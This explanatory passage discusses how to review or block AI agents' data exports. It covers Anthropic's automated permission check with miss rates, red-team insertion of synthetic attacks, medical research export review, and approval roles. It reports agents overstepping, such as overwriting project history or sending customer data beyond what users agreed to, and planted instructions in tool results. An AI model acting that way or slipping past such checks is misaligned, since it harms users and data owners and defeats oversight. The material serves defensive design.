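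The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve something dangerous, or the tool results, which could contain planted instructions. A separate scan checks the results for such instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

This protects the check from manipulation but also hides evidence from it. If the retailer's agent ran a query for customers' names and then emailed the results, the check could infer from the query what the email contained. But if the agent attached a spreadsheet that someone had made last year, the check would have little more than the file's name to judge by. Because file reads skip the check, it also does almost nothing to limit what a research agent reads.

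Anthropic measured the error rates on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 invented attempts to send data out.

| Version | Honest actions blocked | Real oversteps allowed | Invented data thefts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage makes the check far less annoying but lets more harm through. With the retailer's amounts and the rates for data theft, the full check costs about $58 a request when the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 and $6.50 when it is 1 in 10,000. The fast filter alone costs $35 and $19 respectively. So the reasoning stage is worth having when harm is as rare as 1 in 10,000, but not when it is as likely as 1 in 1,000.

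All four figures are lower than the cost of careful review, but the comparison is biased towards the check. Most of the 10,000 honest actions were presumably routine coding steps, whereas an honest export looks much like a theft. If the full check refused half of all honest exports, its cost would rise to about $157 at 1 in 1,000 and to about $106 at 1 in 10,000, where careful review costs $63.

The 17% miss rate also comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Similarly, the check might treat "share the returns data with the supplier" as permission to send customers' names. Independent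 testing has also found that automated permission checks miss some oversteps when the request is deliberately ambiguous.

Anthropic says the check is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure" and still advises users to review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

### Hard denials and the return to a person

By August 2026 Anthropic had added a category of actions that the check should never approve, whatever the user has said. It covers sending code or secrets outside, and organisations can add their own rules. A user who wants such an action has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. In the cost model, this means blocking a whole category, which is right if the category is dangerous enough. Those two options reduce *D*, because an honest user loses a minute or two rather than the whole job.

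The check also takes into account whether a code upload is going to a public, private or trusted destination. The same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes, so this information should reduce both kinds of error.

If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. If no user is present, it stops. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with no harmful actions would reach 20 blocks only after about 5,000 checked actions, unless the false alarms came in clusters. Reaching a limit probably means something has gone wrong, and the program should tell the user why the prompts have returned. With only ordinary prompts, a user who approves out of habit would be judging the session's most suspicious requests.

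Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, worked for Anthropic for two weeks, inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic improved the check in response, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. On new attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the improved check caught about half of those the old version would have missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version would have caught. Over all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

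Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the test with paid testers, because a model graded the harm and users chose their own mode. People may keep manual approval because their work is riskier.

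Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that automated checks can't replace people. Among 21 agent products they examined as of April 2026, they counted 15 that asked for approval during the work, 14 that let users write policies, and none that used a model to judge whether each action served the user's request. They took this as a sign that companies had learned from experience to rely on people. That argument is much weaker now, because Anthropic made such a check its default four months later. Their other main argument still holds. A request often doesn't contain the information needed to judge an action, such as whether a supplier may see customers' names, and a better model can't supply information that nobody has written down. The mistakes about consent in Anthropic's results fit this explanation.

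### Export review in medical research

Medical researchers have long worked in trusted research environments, where they analyse patients' records on a secure system. The records stay on that system, and a person must check any results before the researchers can take them out.

Baragilly, Topham and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying patient-level data risks in trusted research environments*, recreated three cases with invented patients. Staff at PIONEER, a research hub for acute care in Birmingham, had caught the originals before any data left:

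- A file of performance figures for a machine-learning model also contained the patient table that the researchers had trained it on.
- A saved model kept some patients' records as part of its normal working. The researchers had rescaled the values, but the averages they wanted to export alongside the model would have allowed anyone to reverse this.
- A report in web-page format contained an embedded spreadsheet and counts for very small groups.

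Common programming tools gave no warning in such cases. File size was sometimes a clue, because a table of totals takes a few kilobytes while thousands of patients' records usually take more than a megabyte. But the saved model was small and still held patients' data. Baragilly and colleagues treat size as a reason to look more closely, never as proof. They recommend exporting plain text and, where possible, banning file formats that a reviewer can't easily read. The retailer could adopt the same rule so that reviewers can check a file's contents instead of relying on its name.

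Other environments rely more on automatic limits. *DataSHIELD* describes software that checks both the request and the answer, and returns only aggregate results. For example, it refuses to fit a statistical model with too many parameters for the amount of data, because such a model could reveal individual records. The Czech national health system keeps researchers away from real records, according to *Implementation of a National Synthetic Data Infrastructure for Privacy-Preserving Analytical Workflows*. Researchers write and test their queries on artificial data, and staff run the finished queries on the real data. Staff generally remove or merge any group with fewer than ten people before releasing the results.

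The cost model may explain why medical environments review exports that a retailer might block. A leak of patients' records could cost far more than $1,000,000, and refusing to release a finished study could waste months of work. Suppose *L* is $10,000,000, *D* is $10,000, a thorough review costs $100 and the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000. Allowing and blocking would each cost about $10,000, while thorough review would cost about $3,900. Researchers can also usually wait a few days for an answer, which a store manager may not be willing to do. None of these descriptions gives the reviewers' miss rate, so it is unknown how much they catch.

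Review at the exit also covers only data that leaves by that route. In April 2026 there were reports that records from UK Biobank, a large British health study, were on sale on commercial websites overseas. The records did not include participants' names. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argue from this case that after institutions approve a researcher, they have to keep overseeing how people use the data.

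### Partial answers

A risky request doesn't have to end in a full answer or none. The system can give the agent something less useful to a thief, which changes both losses. If a partial answer would cause a loss of *L′* in the wrong hands and costs an honest user *D′*, its expected cost is:

pL′ + (1 − p)D′

Suppose giving the agent only monthly totals costs an honest user $40 in extra work, and a leak of those totals would cause a loss of $10,000. The expected cost is then about $50 if the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 and $41 if it is 1 in 10,000. Both are lower than the expected cost of careful review. For the question about returns, the extra work would be close to zero because the agent needed only totals.

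| Partial answer | What an honest user still gets | What a thief still gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals | Trends and comparisons | Little about any one person | Small groups, and totals that someone can subtract from each other |
| A sample | A look at real cases, such as customers' comments | The sampled records | Repeated samples add up |
| Masked records | Patterns across individual customers | Everything except the masked fields | Other data can sometimes reverse the masking |
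| A delay | The full answer, later | The full answer, unless someone intervenes | No protection if nobody uses the time |

Masking the whole table is the easiest of these options to overrate. If the masked records could still cause a loss of $300,000, a 1 in 1,000 chance of that loss brings the expected cost to at least $300, which is more than the cost of blocking the export. Masking can fail this way when the same export contains the information needed to reverse it, as happened with the rescaled patient records at PIONEER. Masking works better on a small number of rows.

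Repeated samples are safer if the system returns the same 200 customer records each time, because nobody then gains anything by asking again.

Delay suits requests that are probably honest but large. Yan suggests a short countdown for actions that the user can cancel or reverse. For an export, the whole delay has to come before the data leaves, and it needs an alert or a reviewer. In the Cloudflare theft, holding the export for an hour would have changed nothing unless an alert had led someone to look.

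The system should tell the agent which data it has left out. Otherwise the agent may present a figure based on 200 customers as if it described all of them.

### Who should approve

The manager who asked for the export knows what it is for, but also wants the job finished and may not know how sensitive the data is. Medical environments mostly have someone else decide whether to release data. In *E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)*, the researcher first declares that the file identifies nobody. A project controller, chosen by the lead investigator or sometimes by the data's custodian, then reviews the file, and the system releases it only if the controller approves. The system keeps a copy of everything that leaves.

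The approval also has to control whether results can leave the environment. *The challenges of replication* compares two English environments as they were at the time of its studies. NHS England had an independent team to check results. In Greater Manchester, another analyst was supposed to check them, but the software didn't enforce this, so the check depended on users' training. *FAIR by design (TRACE)* describes an environment where the data's owner reviews results by hand, but the environment's developers haven't yet built a monitored process for exporting them.

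For the retailer, a reasonable division would be:

| Request | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Return rates for the manager who asked | Allow | A fixed rule |
| A supplier's own return rates, sent to that supplier | Ask | The manager |
| Customer records for a known auditor | Hold, then ask | The owner of the customer data |
| A file of unknown origin, addressed outside the company | Offer totals, and ask if they aren't enough | The owner of the data, with the gap in the records marked |
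| The customer table, addressed to an unknown destination | Block | Nobody during the session; the security team can change the rule later |

The owner of the customer data would see only a few requests a week, so careful review should be realistic. Owners would still need written criteria, because reasonable people disagree about what is safe. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the most relaxed reviewer called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the most cautious called 45 safe.

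*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The paper also recommends planting known bad requests in the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. The retailer could then replace the borrowed miss rates in the cost model with its own. If its reviewers missed 24 of 100 planted exports, their true miss rate on exports of that kind would probably be between about 17% and 33%. The planted exports have to be rare enough that reviewers don't expect them, so collecting 100 results could take a small team many months.
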